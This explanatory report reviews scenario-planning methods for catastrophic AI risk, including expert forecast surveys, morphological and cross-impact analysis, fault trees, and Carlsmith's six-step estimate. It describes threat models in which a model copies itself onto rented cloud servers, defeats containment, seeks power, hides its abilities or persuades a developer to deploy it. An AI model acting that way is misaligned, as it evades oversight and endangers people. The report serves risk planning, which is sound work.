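# Planning for catastrophic AI risk across many possible futures: scenario spaces, representative scenarios and robust countermeasures

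## Why plan for many futures and not one forecast

Planning for catastrophic AI risk means choosing countermeasures before anyone knows how advanced artificial intelligence will develop. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large and widespread harm, up to human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. A countermeasure is a precaution against such harm, such as a policy, a technical safeguard or a state's ability to shut down a data centre at short notice. One way to choose among countermeasures is to forecast when AI will reach some level of ability and prepare for that. Another is to describe many ways the future could go and look for countermeasures that help in most of them, a method military and corporate planners used long before the AI debate.

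This second approach uses scenarios, each a possible course of events described in enough detail to plan against. "AI gets out of control" is too vague to count. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) offers a usable scenario, in which an unreleased model copies itself out of its developer's systems and onto rented cloud computers. An official can ask who would notice, which agency would be responsible and what law would let that agency order the computers shut down.

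Scenarios differ along dimensions, which are uncertain features of the future such as the pace of AI progress. Each dimension can take several values, such as "slow" or "fast". The scenario space is the set of all scenarios that the chosen dimensions and values allow. It grows quickly as dimensions are added, and two dimensions with three values each already allow nine scenarios.

### Predict-then-act and its limits

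Much of policy analysis, engineering and finance runs on a method that Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, call predict-then-act. An analyst lists the possible outcomes, attaches a probability to each, scores every option under every outcome, and picks the option with the best average:

expected value of option a = p₁ × u(a, s₁) + p₂ × u(a, s₂) + … + pₙ × u(a, sₙ)

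Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n outcomes, and u(a, s) is how well things turn out if the planner chooses a and s happens. Lempert and colleagues write that this is the only logically consistent basis for a decision when its assumptions hold. A fire insurer with decades of claims from similar houses comes close to meeting those assumptions.

A planner faces deep uncertainty when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the model or the list of outcomes. Lempert and colleagues also include disagreement over how good or bad an outcome would be. Advanced AI clearly meets this definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, traces much of the dispute among experts to disagreements about how the technology works. They disagree about whether present methods would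 reach human-level ability if developers simply scaled them up, how fast that ability would spread through the economy, and how fast AI would improve once it did AI research itself. Even people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, disagree on these questions.

Averaging across possible futures does not solve this problem, because someone has to supply the probabilities. On long-range questions such as climate policy, Lempert and colleagues expect the opposing parties to choose whichever probabilities favour the policy they already want. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that under such conditions, advice based on predictions can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions.

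A planner can start from the options instead of a single forecast, and ask in which scenarios each option would fail. The planner then prefers a robust option, one that performs acceptably across many scenarios, even if it is not the best in any of them. The drawback is that some other option would probably have done better in whichever scenario occurs.

### From Kahn's scenarios to RAND's computers

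Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND in the 1950s, did the most to bring the word "scenario" into planning. Nobody had experienced a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so Kahn imagined sequences of events through which one might begin and unfold, wrote them out, and used them to test military plans. In the 1960s he applied the technique to the future of society and business.

The oil company Shell made scenario planning famous. In the early 1970s, a planning group under Pierre Wack gave Shell's managers several accounts of the oil market, including one in which producing countries held back supply and prices jumped. When Arab producers imposed an embargo in October 1973, the managers had already thought about such a shock. Lempert and colleagues write that when oil prices collapsed in the early 1980s, Shell responded more nimbly because its management had considered that possibility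 too. These episodes became well known because they went well, so they are weak evidence of how often such exercises help.

In a typical exercise, a group names the decision it faces, lists the outside forces that could affect it, ranks them by importance and uncertainty, and writes three or four stories around the highest-ranked forces. Lempert and colleagues value the method for getting managers to take uncomfortable futures seriously. But they find the choice of three or four stories from a vast number ultimately arbitrary, and object that the method gives a group no systematic way to compare policies once it has written the stories.

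Computer models of the period had a different weakness. The *Limits to Growth* study of 1972 relied on a single model, World3, in which economic growth tended strongly to end in collapse. Economists objected that World3 left out prices, which rise as a resource runs short and push people towards substitutes. A model that included prices, they argued, might not predict collapse at all. No test could settle which version was right about the next hundred years.

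In a 2003 study, Lempert and colleagues combined the two traditions. They used a computer to generate hundreds to millions of scenarios from many different assumptions, and then to search them for cases in which a proposed strategy failed.

### The record of AI forecasts

The argument for treating AI in this way rests heavily on how forecasts of it have changed. Language models drafted most of the RAND review and staff checked it, so its central numbers are better taken from the original surveys. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers who had published at leading AI venues when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They surveyed 738 researchers between June and August 2022, and the combined forecast reached a 50%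 chance in 2060. When they surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, that date had moved to 2047.

So the estimate moved 13 years in about 14 months, after moving only one year between 2016 and 2022. The jump may well have been a sensible response to new evidence, since OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. But if so, the earlier stability was no sign that the researchers knew the answer. The date has also moved further away at times. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a 2019 survey of some of the people who had answered in 2016, and their 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076.

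Changing a question's wording shifts the answers about as much as a year of news does. Grace and colleagues asked half of their 2023 respondents how many years it would take for the chance of the event to reach 50%, and the answer was 17 years. They asked the other half for the chance by each of several future years, and those answers implied 34 years. Sarma and colleagues put such effects at ten to fifteen years, slightly less than the gap here. The gap is much larger between questions about tasks and questions about jobs. The 50% date for the "full automation of labor" was 2116, 69 years after the date for machines that can do every task. Such machines ought to be able to do every job, and Grace and colleagues do not know why the two dates differ.

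The median also doesn't show how wide the forecast is. The forecast that gave even odds by 2047 also gave a 10% chance by 2027, which a government planning only for 2047 would have ignored.

Since mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has surveyed a standing panel. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These famous mathematics problems each carry a million-dollar reward. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts put the chance at around 81% and another quarter at only 30%. An AI system solved one of the problems in the autumn of 2026. Hardly anyone who planned around 2040 would have been ready, although a single event cannot refute a 60% forecast. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI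 Timelines* (June 2026) covers the panel's eighth round, the first to repeat a question from the opening round. Repeating questions to a standing panel makes it easier to tell whether forecasts shifted because people changed their minds or because different people answered.

More time and better incentives have not made forecasters agree. In 2022 the institute ran a tournament in which experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of short-range forecasts about world events, spent months trying to persuade each other about threats to humanity. Convergence Analysis, a research group that promotes scenario planning, quotes the organisers as puzzled that the two sides did not converge after exchanging millions of words. Grace and colleagues cite median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100: 0.38% among the superforecasters and 3% among the AI experts.

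A difference that large can change whether a policy is worth adopting. Suppose a countermeasure would remove the risk entirely and costs one hundredth of the loss a catastrophe would cause. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above 1%, so a government should buy it if it trusts the AI experts but not if it trusts the superforecasters.

Views in November 2026 were no closer together. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) described a change of mind over about three months. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027, in large part because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. Three days later, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026),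 the head of the Alignment Research Center gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the chance that runaway progress in AI research produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at up to 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, whereas Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. They disagree mainly about whether AI systems could keep improving themselves for long on a fixed stock of computers. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be very confident that they could. Both said that society needs a plan whichever estimate is right, and that it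 doesn't have one.

### Britain prepares for influenza

Britain's experience with COVID-19 shows what can happen when a government prepares for the risk it ranks highest. According to Mengesha and colleagues, pandemic influenza was at the top of the national risk register, which ranks threats by likelihood and impact, from 2008 to 2020. The pandemic that arrived in 2020 was a coronavirus, and people without symptoms spread it. The preparations had not allowed for that, and Mengesha and colleagues judge that this made the response ineffective.

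The officials correctly expected a pandemic of a respiratory disease, but they missed that healthy-looking people might spread it, which affected which countermeasures would work. Asking visibly ill people to stay at home achieves a great deal if only they spread the disease, but if healthy-looking people spread it too, a country needs ways to find infections without visible symptoms, and it needs them early. Scenarios that varied who could spread the disease would probably have exposed this gap, though nobody can say how much harm a broader plan would have prevented. An official review later recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios and paying closer attention to how they interact.

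The same system does not suit AI well. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the assessment behind the register excludes emerging risks more than two years away. In 2026 it would therefore exclude a catastrophe that experts expected in 2030, however likely they thought it was.

### What a planner loses by ignoring probability

Forecasts of AI have done better over one year than over twenty. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews predictions made for 2025, which were collectively about right on benchmark scores, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care. The forecasters were unusual. Their median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2030, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* links the survey to the outlook in which automated AI research brings a surge in ability. Still, their predictions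 would have helped someone planning a year ahead.

Sarma and colleagues also find some longer-term trends informative. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and performance has risen fairly regularly with it. They count investment as evidence too, but caution that the companies spending the most also make the boldest claims. Surveys, prediction markets and forecasting models based on computing power have all shifted towards earlier dates in recent years, and they consider this shift more informative than any single estimate.

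Giving every scenario equal standing also wastes money, because planners can imagine endless catastrophes but have finite budgets. It treats a one-in-ten chance like a one-in-a-million chance. Whoever writes the scenarios still weights them by choosing how many to devote to each threat. Of the 15 national planning scenarios from which the US emergency agency FEMA derived its list of needed capabilities, 12 concerned terrorism, and Mengesha and colleagues report that the list also leaned towards terrorism. Convergence Analysis concedes that few strategies work everywhere, and that when one works in some scenarios and fails in others, somebody has to judge which group is more likely.

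Sarma and colleagues answer by pointing to defence planners, who prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They pick scenarios that are plausible, consequential and require preparation. But calling a scenario plausible is itself a rough judgement of its probability, so this practice still relies on probabilities, though only coarse ones.

Rough probability estimates are often enough to decide whether to plan. Erdil and Kokotajlo's estimates differ by a factor of more than two, but both want a plan because either estimate is far above the level at which planning becomes worthwhile. The superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates differ by a factor of eight, and if a countermeasure is worthwhile only when the probability exceeds 1%, one group's estimate justifies it and the other's does not. In that case the probabilities cannot settle the choice, and decision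 theorists disagree about which rule to use.

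## Building a space of scenarios from its dimensions

Whichever rule planners prefer, they need a list of scenarios to apply it to. A group that writes three or four stories from intuition cannot tell what it left out. In general morphological analysis, analysts instead split the future into dimensions and combine the possible values of each in every possible way. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed the method at the California Institute of Technology in the late 1940s. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) describes later uses that range from engineering design to creative writing.

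### Combining values and removing conflicts

The analysts first choose the dimensions and list the values each one can take. A combination contains one value from every dimension, so the number of combinations is a product:

combinations = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ

Here n is the number of dimensions, v₁ is the number of values the first dimension can take, and so on. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) gives the example of seven dimensions with six values each, which yield 279,936 combinations, too many for anyone to examine one at a time.

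The consistency check avoids this problem by comparing values in pairs. Analysts take two values from different dimensions and ask whether both could hold in the same future. If they decide not, they delete every combination containing that pair. Seven dimensions form 21 pairs of dimensions, each with 36 pairs of values, so 756 judgements are enough to check all 279,936 combinations. According to Ritchey, the check can typically remove 90% or even 99% of them.

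Two values can conflict because they are logically contradictory. *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) gives an example from a Swedish study of bomb shelters, where the state could not build shelters only in the largest cities and also give everyone in Sweden the same quality of shelter. Other conflicts rest on experience. A study of disaster planning in Kobe ruled out preventing earthquakes because nobody yet knows how to. Analysts also rule out pairs they think undesirable, as Swedish fire chiefs did when they objected to supplying specialised equipment to crews without the training to use it. Excluding undesirable pairs makes sense when the combinations are policies under design, but it would be a mistake in a study of catastrophes, because the undesirable futures are the ones to prepare for.

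A small invented example has three dimensions with two values each. AI progress is either slow or fast. Alignment methods, the techniques developers use to make AI systems pursue the intended goals, either keep working as the systems become more capable or fail. The leading states either have binding commitments to cooperate or are rivals. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and 12 pairs of values from different dimensions to compare.

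Suppose the analysts object to only one pair, fast progress with binding cooperation. States need time to agree on terms and to work out how to verify that the others are complying, and the analysts judge that fast progress would leave them too little. Two of the eight combinations contain this pair. Deleting them leaves six scenarios:

| Scenario | Pace of progress | Alignment methods | Relations between leading states |
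|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | slow | hold | cooperation |
| S2 | slow | hold | rivalry |
| S3 | slow | fail | cooperation |
| S4 | slow | fail | rivalry |
| S5 | fast | hold | rivalry |
| S6 | fast | fail | rivalry |

The deletion is debatable, because a frightening jump in AI's abilities might instead push governments into a hasty treaty. Ritchey advises analysts to write down the reason for each judgement as they make it, since they will soon forget the reason and others will ask for it.

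Analysts can also easily delete too many scenarios. Suppose they expect fast progress to cause rivalry, and rivalry to leave developers little time for safety research. They might conclude that fast progress and working alignment methods are incompatible, and delete S5. But in their argument, the pace of progress affects alignment only through rivalry. Ritchey warns that analysts who turn an indirect link like this into a separate rule against the pair will lose combinations that could occur. S5 could occur if developers found alignment methods that work even in a race.

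Ritchey notes that the check often leaves large spaces in studies of long-term futures, because analysts can confidently rule out few developments. In the invented example, three quarters of the combinations remain.

### Fifteen million combinations

Real studies soon have too many combinations for a person to check by hand. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Hua and Belfield of how well EU competition law would work under different courses of AI development. Its variables allowed 486 combinations, so Hua and Belfield assessed the law against nearly every variable separately. This misses how the variables interact. For example, slow progress may look safer than fast progress when considered alone, but if alignment turned out to be easy, people might prefer to have advanced AI sooner.

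Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), of the US National Intelligence University, tried to keep the combinations in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*. They chose 14 dimensions. Six concern the technology, including its capability, the speed of the transition to advanced AI and the date of arrival. Three cover competition and the main kinds of risk, and five cover control, including technical safety methods and international governance. Four dimensions have four values each and ten have three, which gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations. The paper's text gives the total number of values as 47, but the correct sum is 4 × 4 + 10 × 3 = 46, as in its results table and appendix.

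Kilian and colleagues then surveyed people who work on AI, its risks or its governance, including some at leading AI companies, along with people from online forums on AI alignment. They asked how likely each value was and how large an impact it would have on society and security. They received 79 completed surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact, which many experts found hard to judge with confidence. A "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it within minutes, hours or days, had the highest impact score, 0.88 out of 1, and a likelihood of 0.45. An AI arms race scored almost as high on impact, at 0.86, and higher on likelihood, at 0.67.

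Respondents were told to judge each value independently, so these likelihoods show how plausible each value looked by itself and are not probabilities in the usual sense. For the arrival of advanced AI, respondents gave 42% to under 20 years, 66% to 20–40 years and 43% to over 40 years, which adds up to 151%.

Kilian and colleagues next scored pairs of values by averaging their likelihoods. Human-level AI had a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive transition 0.55, so the pair got 0.53. This method cannot show whether two values conflict. "Low capability" means that AI stays roughly as able as it was in 2022, which rules out a fast takeoff by definition. Yet the likelihoods of these two values, 0.27 and 0.45, average 0.36, more than the 0.33 that respondents gave to a slow transition on its own.

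The paper describes a consistency check, but it probably removed very few pairs. Kilian and colleagues report 1,120 pairs after the check, whereas 46 values in 14 dimensions form only 981 pairs of values from different dimensions. The appendix also defines three superintelligence scenarios. Counting those as a fifteenth dimension brings the total to 1,119, which is so close to 1,120 that the check may have excluded only pairs of values from the same dimension.

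To get from pairs to scenarios, they used k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a number of groups chosen by the user. It assigns each point to the group with the nearest average, recalculates the averages and repeats until the groups settle. Kilian and colleagues asked for four groups, assigned each value to the group where it scored highest, and wrote a story around each set of values:

| Scenario | Arrival of advanced AI | What happens | Main danger |
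|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | after about 2062 | countries turn inward and AI stays weak and widely available | misuse, especially cyberattacks |
| Accelerating Change | about 2042 to 2062 | technology giants gain power at the expense of states | institutions cannot keep up |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | about 2042 to 2062 | general ability emerges from networks of interacting AI systems | misaligned goals spread through the networks |
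| Emergence | before about 2042 | a fast takeoff in a non-Western state during an arms race | AI systems seek power |

They judged Emergence the least likely of the four and the most damaging.

Convergence Analysis argues that these scenarios can predict no better than the expert forecasts behind them. Even perfect forecasts of single values would not show which values occur together. The algorithm grouped pairs with similar scores and did not compare whole futures, so two values could end up in the same scenario because respondents had rated them alike. Accelerating Change, for instance, combines improving safety standards with a hostile geopolitical climate, which Kilian and colleagues themselves call less intuitive. The list of dimensions, with a definition for every value, is probably more useful than the scenarios. Later AI studies, including those by the UK government and the think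 tank Centre for Future Generations, also had to choose a handful of scenarios.

### Scoring how values affect each other

In cross-impact balance, a method that Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, experts score how strongly each value of a dimension promotes or hinders every value in the other dimensions, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). A study typically has 10 to 20 dimensions with two to four values each (Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues, 2020, *Socio-technical energy scenarios*).

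A computer then tests each combination. For every value in a dimension, including those the combination does not contain, it adds up the support from the rest of the combination:

support for value l = C(z₁ → l) + C(z₂ → l) + … , over all the other dimensions

Here z₁, z₂ and so on are the combination's values in those other dimensions, and C(z₁ → l) is the experts' score for the effect of z₁ on l. A combination is self-consistent if its value in every dimension has at least as much support as any alternative.

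The three dimensions of the invented example are enough to show this. Suppose the experts give the scores below, with causes in the rows and effects in the columns, and decide that alignment does not affect the other two.

| | slow | fast | hold | fail | cooperation | rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **slow** | | | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| **fast** | | | −2 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| **cooperation** | +2 | −2 | +1 | −1 | | |
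| **rivalry** | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | | |

S5 combines fast progress, alignment methods that hold, and rivalry. It does not pass, because "hold" scores −3 (−2 from fast progress and −1 from rivalry) while "fail" scores +3. S6 passes because each of its states outscores the alternative, with "fail" at +3 against −3, "rivalry" at +2 against −2 and "fast" at +1 against −1. S1 also passes, but S2, S3 and S4 do not.

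So this test rejects four scenarios that the consistency check kept. A combination passes the consistency check if it could happen, but it passes cross-impact balance only if none of its parts is under pressure from the others to change. S4, which combines slow progress, failing methods and rivalry, is under such pressure because rivalry pushes states to speed up. But it could last for years, and a catastrophe could happen in that time. A planner would do better to use the scores to understand the six scenarios than to delete four of them.

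A single disputed judgement can also change which scenarios pass. Some experts might expect fast progress to help alignment, because AI systems would do much of the research. If they score its effect as +2 on "hold" and −2 on "fail", then in a fast, competitive world "hold" totals +1 and "fail" totals −1. S5 now passes and S6, the worst of the six, does not.

Energy researchers use cross-impact balance more than AI researchers do. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues compared 16 studies that joined stories about society to models of energy supply and demand, and found that most still built the stories by intuition or from a few chosen axes. Supporters of cross-impact balance argue that another team can trace and repeat its steps, and that it can produce many more scenarios. One study of Germany produced 1,725 scenarios for statistical analysis and worked out four in detail.

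### An AI model as the expert panel

Scoring takes a great deal of experts' time, since 15 dimensions of three values each require 1,890 scores. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) gave this work to a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for a study of Germany's energy transition to 2050. The model played five experts, in fields such as regulation, technology and public behaviour. Ross and Ross told it to make the experts argue and not agree too quickly, then to record one agreed score for each effect and the panel's confidence in that score, from 1 to 5.

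Ross and Ross next ran 10,000 simulations of the period from 2025 to 2050, in five-year steps. Each run drew its scores at random from ranges around the agreed scores, with wider ranges where confidence was low. The runs also included random shocks to represent disturbances. Varying the scores partly solves the problem with S5 and S6, since a future that depends on one exact set of scores will appear in only some of the runs. A growing share of runs reached emissions in line with net zero by 2050.

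Ross and Ross estimate that the approach can produce a new set of scenarios in days instead of months. Readers can look up the argument behind any score in the transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words. But Ross and Ross report no comparison with scores from human experts. One model played all five "experts", so they probably share its errors, and random draws around the agreed scores will not reveal those errors. Ross and Ross suggest that a different model could play each expert. This might help a little, but models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes.

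They also caution that a self-consistent combination can still be hard to defend as a story. The simulated panel would need a further check for AI risk in particular, because human experts disagree widely about it. An agreed score hides that disagreement, so running the analysis separately with each camp's scores would be more informative.

### Futures that drop out of the space

A scenario space contains only the scenarios its dimensions can describe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six risks, from biological and other weapons of mass destruction to a gradual loss of control, using seven dimensions. None of these dimensions appears in the invented example. They include whether anyone intends the harm, whether people or AI systems cause it, whether it involves one AI system or several interacting, and whether its causes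 form a linear chain or feed back on one another.

The choice of dimensions affects which countermeasures look useful. Chin classifies an attack with such weapons as intentional, and lists customer identity checks among the measures against intentional harm. The invented example has no dimension for deliberate misuse, so these checks would appear worthless in all six scenarios, and S1 would look safe even if terrorists were using AI to design a virus. Britain's influenza planners left a similar gap when they did not allow for infection by people without symptoms. A consistency check would not reveal such a gap, because it only removes combinations.

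Convergence Analysis holds that the right set of dimensions depends on the question. A planner can choose dimensions by working backwards from the countermeasures under discussion. If a countermeasure has no effect anywhere in the space, it may be useless or the space may be missing a dimension, and a planner should find out which before dropping the countermeasure.

Checking values only in pairs can also leave impossible combinations in the space. Suppose three dimensions each record whether a different country controls more than 40% of the world's AI computing power. Any two of the countries could, so every pair of values passes, but all three could not, because their shares would add up to more than 120%. Checking sets of three values would catch this, but for the dimensions in Kilian and colleagues, it would raise the number of judgements from 981 to 12,856.

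Cross-impact balance can also miss interactions among three or more factors, because it adds up effects that experts scored one pair at a time. Special rules can correct for this, but only for interactions that somebody has already thought of. Ross and Ross added one such rule because their simulated panel thought that quick permits help power grid construction more when the public also supports it. The rule strengthens the effect of quick permits when both conditions hold.

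The consistency check also reduces matters of degree to a yes or no. Zwicky worked by hand and marked pairs only as possible or impossible. Ritchey, who has software to keep track, normally adds a middle grade for pairs that are possible but unlikely. Fast progress with binding cooperation may well belong in that middle grade. If so, the analysts would restore two scenarios, including one in which progress is fast, alignment methods fail and the leading states have a treaty in force. A plan for that future might use the treaty's inspectors to find and shut down dangerous systems, which is not an option in S6.

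The wording of the values matters too. "Binding cooperation" could mean a full inspection regime, which takes years, or a short agreement to pause the largest training runs, which two frightened governments might reach in weeks. Ritchey suggests splitting a value when it covers cases that differ in ways that matter to other dimensions, and merging two neighbouring values when the analysts judge them the same way in every comparison.

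For catastrophic risk, wrongly deleting a scenario is usually worse than wrongly keeping one. An unnecessary scenario takes some time to analyze, but nobody tests countermeasures against a deleted one. In *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2022) raise a related objection to versions of cross-impact analysis that use no probabilities. They consider these versions problematic for risk assessment, which usually aims for an estimate that may be too high but is never too low. If the rejected scenarios include dangerous ones, the remaining set will make the future look safer than it is.

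Finally, each of the six scenarios keeps the same values throughout, although progress might be slow until 2032 and then fast, or an accident might turn rivals into partners. Analysts can add values such as "slow, then fast", or move through time in steps as Ross and Ross did, but the number of combinations grows quickly either way. A combination also doesn't give the order of events, which analysts can set out in an event tree. In S6, a planner would want to know whether alignment methods fail before or after companies have put AI systems in charge of power grids, because there is still time to keep the systems out only if the methods fail first.

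## Pathways to catastrophe and the probabilities placed on them

A combination such as S6 leaves out the order of events, so analysts also describe sequences of events that end in catastrophe. They can then look for steps where a countermeasure would break the sequence, and estimate the chance of each step.

### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from a harm and works backwards to its causes. Engineers use fault trees to study events such as accidents at nuclear power stations. An AND gate joins causes that must all be present, and an OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough.

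Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for one kind of AI catastrophe, in which an AI system improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people and then takes control from them. Six conditions must all hold:

- Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
- People build a system able to start the process.
- Containment fails.
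- Human attempts to give the system safe goals fail.
- The system does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from causing harm.

Blocking any one of the six conditions would prevent this catastrophe. Lower layers of the tree break some conditions into their causes, and Barrett and Baum mark where countermeasures would act. For example, boards that review risky research could stop a project from building the self-improving system or make its developers contain it.

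The choice between an AND gate and an OR gate can matter as much as the probabilities. Suppose two safeguards each have an independent 30% chance of failing. The chance of catastrophe is 9% (0.3 × 0.3) if both must fail, and 51% (1 − 0.7 × 0.7) if one failure is enough. Barrett and Baum did not know which gate applied to some safety measures. Safe goals built in before self-improvement starts might be enough, or they might work only if people keep correcting the system as it improves, so the diagram labels that gate "AND/OR?". They also seem to have made a mistake about containment. They write that it fails if either the limits on self-improvement or the restraints on the resulting superintelligence fail, but their next sentence requires both.

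The tree has no probabilities attached, so it shows only which combinations of events would end in catastrophe. Adding probabilities would take a lot of work. Encouraging safety research is a single countermeasure, but it acts on 30 of the tree's lowest-level events and could affect each one differently.

### Sorting catastrophes with yes-or-no questions

Barrett and Baum cover one kind of catastrophe, while Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, aim for exhaustive categories. They consider any AI technology that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, that people could not stop, and that would leave the planet unfit for human life. They call a technology with the first two properties "prepotent". Such a technology need not be superintelligent. A system that copied itself too fast for anyone to intervene would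 qualify, much as a virus can kill a far more intelligent animal.

Their decision tree sorts every such event by asking questions about the developers, in a fixed order, and stopping at the first "yes":

| Question | Category if "yes" | What would help to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Was no single team mainly responsible for the technology? | uncoordinated development | trusted assessments of what public algorithms and hardware could do in combination |
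| Did the team fail to see that it was, or would become, prepotent? | unrecognised prepotence | a theory for recognising such systems, including ones that hide their abilities |
| Did the team fail to see that people could not survive it? | unrecognised misalignment | reliable ways to align systems and detect misalignment |
| Did deployment happen without the team's permission? | involuntary deployment | protection against accidents, theft and misuse |
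| None of the above | voluntary deployment | keeping the technology from reckless or malicious people |

The last row covers all remaining events. The tree uses only facts about the developers to assign each event a category and a type of prevention, but it does not give probabilities.

The tree is complete only for human extinction, which Critch and Krueger chose as the outcome because people can agree on what it means. A disaster that killed a hundred million people would fall outside the tree. Critch and Krueger separately list social conditions that make extinction more likely, such as a race between developers, and say that list is incomplete. A single category can also contain scenarios that would need different countermeasures from a government. "Voluntary deployment", for example, covers both a terrorist group and a well-meaning developer whom an AI system has talked into deployment.

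### Causal maps

A causal map shows claims as nodes and influences as arrows, and one node can influence many others. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) presents such a map of the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic risk from advanced AI. The project team built it from the literature and conversations with experts, starting from an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The map shows which disagreements affect which conclusions. The accompanying software can also calculate how likely the outcomes are, but someone must first get the input probabilities from experts.

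Causal maps are good at showing shared causes, which simple multiplication leaves out. Take the two safeguards again, each with a 30% chance of failing. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and each safeguard fails half the time under fast progress and a tenth of the time under slow. Each still fails 30% of the time overall. But the chance that both fail is 0.5 × 0.5² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 13%, rather than the 9% from multiplying 30% by 30%, because fast progress makes both more likely to fail.

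Drawing these maps by hand is slow. The thesis *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025) describes a system in which language models do part of the work. The models turn a written argument into a hierarchy of causes, then add probabilities to make a Bayesian network, a causal map in which each node's probability depends on the nodes that influence it. This could make it much easier to compare different writers' views, though the network will lack any cause that the writer forgot. According to the thesis chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, the MTAIR software demonstration used an existing estimate by Joseph Carlsmith as its "inside view", a forecast based on how the risk works rather than on the record of similar cases.

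### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* as a draft in 2021. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or political strategy, and that can make plans and understand their own situation. Carlsmith split the route to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened:

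| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause great harm, say over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
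| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's estimate was roughly 5%. A year later he raised it to more than 10%, according to *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the work.

Small changes to the estimates for each step can change the total that much. Few people could defend an estimate of 40% against someone who preferred 50%, yet adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps raises the total to 12%, and subtracting ten points lowers it to 1.8%.

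The probability given to the first step is also out of date. AI has advanced so far since 2021 that many people would now treat that step as nearly certain. Setting its probability to 100% raises the total to about 8% if the other probabilities stay the same, but they might well change too, because AI arriving earlier leaves less time to solve the alignment problem.

### Chains that shrink a risk and stories that inflate it

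Multiplying the probabilities in a long chain of conditions can produce a low number even when each estimate looks generous. Ten steps at 90% each give a total of 35%. People are often reluctant to say 99%, and this reluctance can lower the total further with every step they add.

It is also hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. To estimate Carlsmith's fifth step, a reader has to picture a world in which companies deployed dangerous systems that then did a trillion dollars of damage. That world has probably handled AI badly in general, so its chance of losing control may be higher than a reader would estimate from today's conditions. But the damage might also frighten governments into acting, which could lower the chance.

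The Alignment Newsletter, which summarises safety research, treated Carlsmith's 5% as a lower bound because the six claims add many assumptions that other risk scenarios need not satisfy. Critch and Krueger make a similar point about human survival, which requires breathable air, drinkable water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures. Any particular way of destroying these conditions may be unlikely, but the chance that at least one of many ways occurs is much higher.

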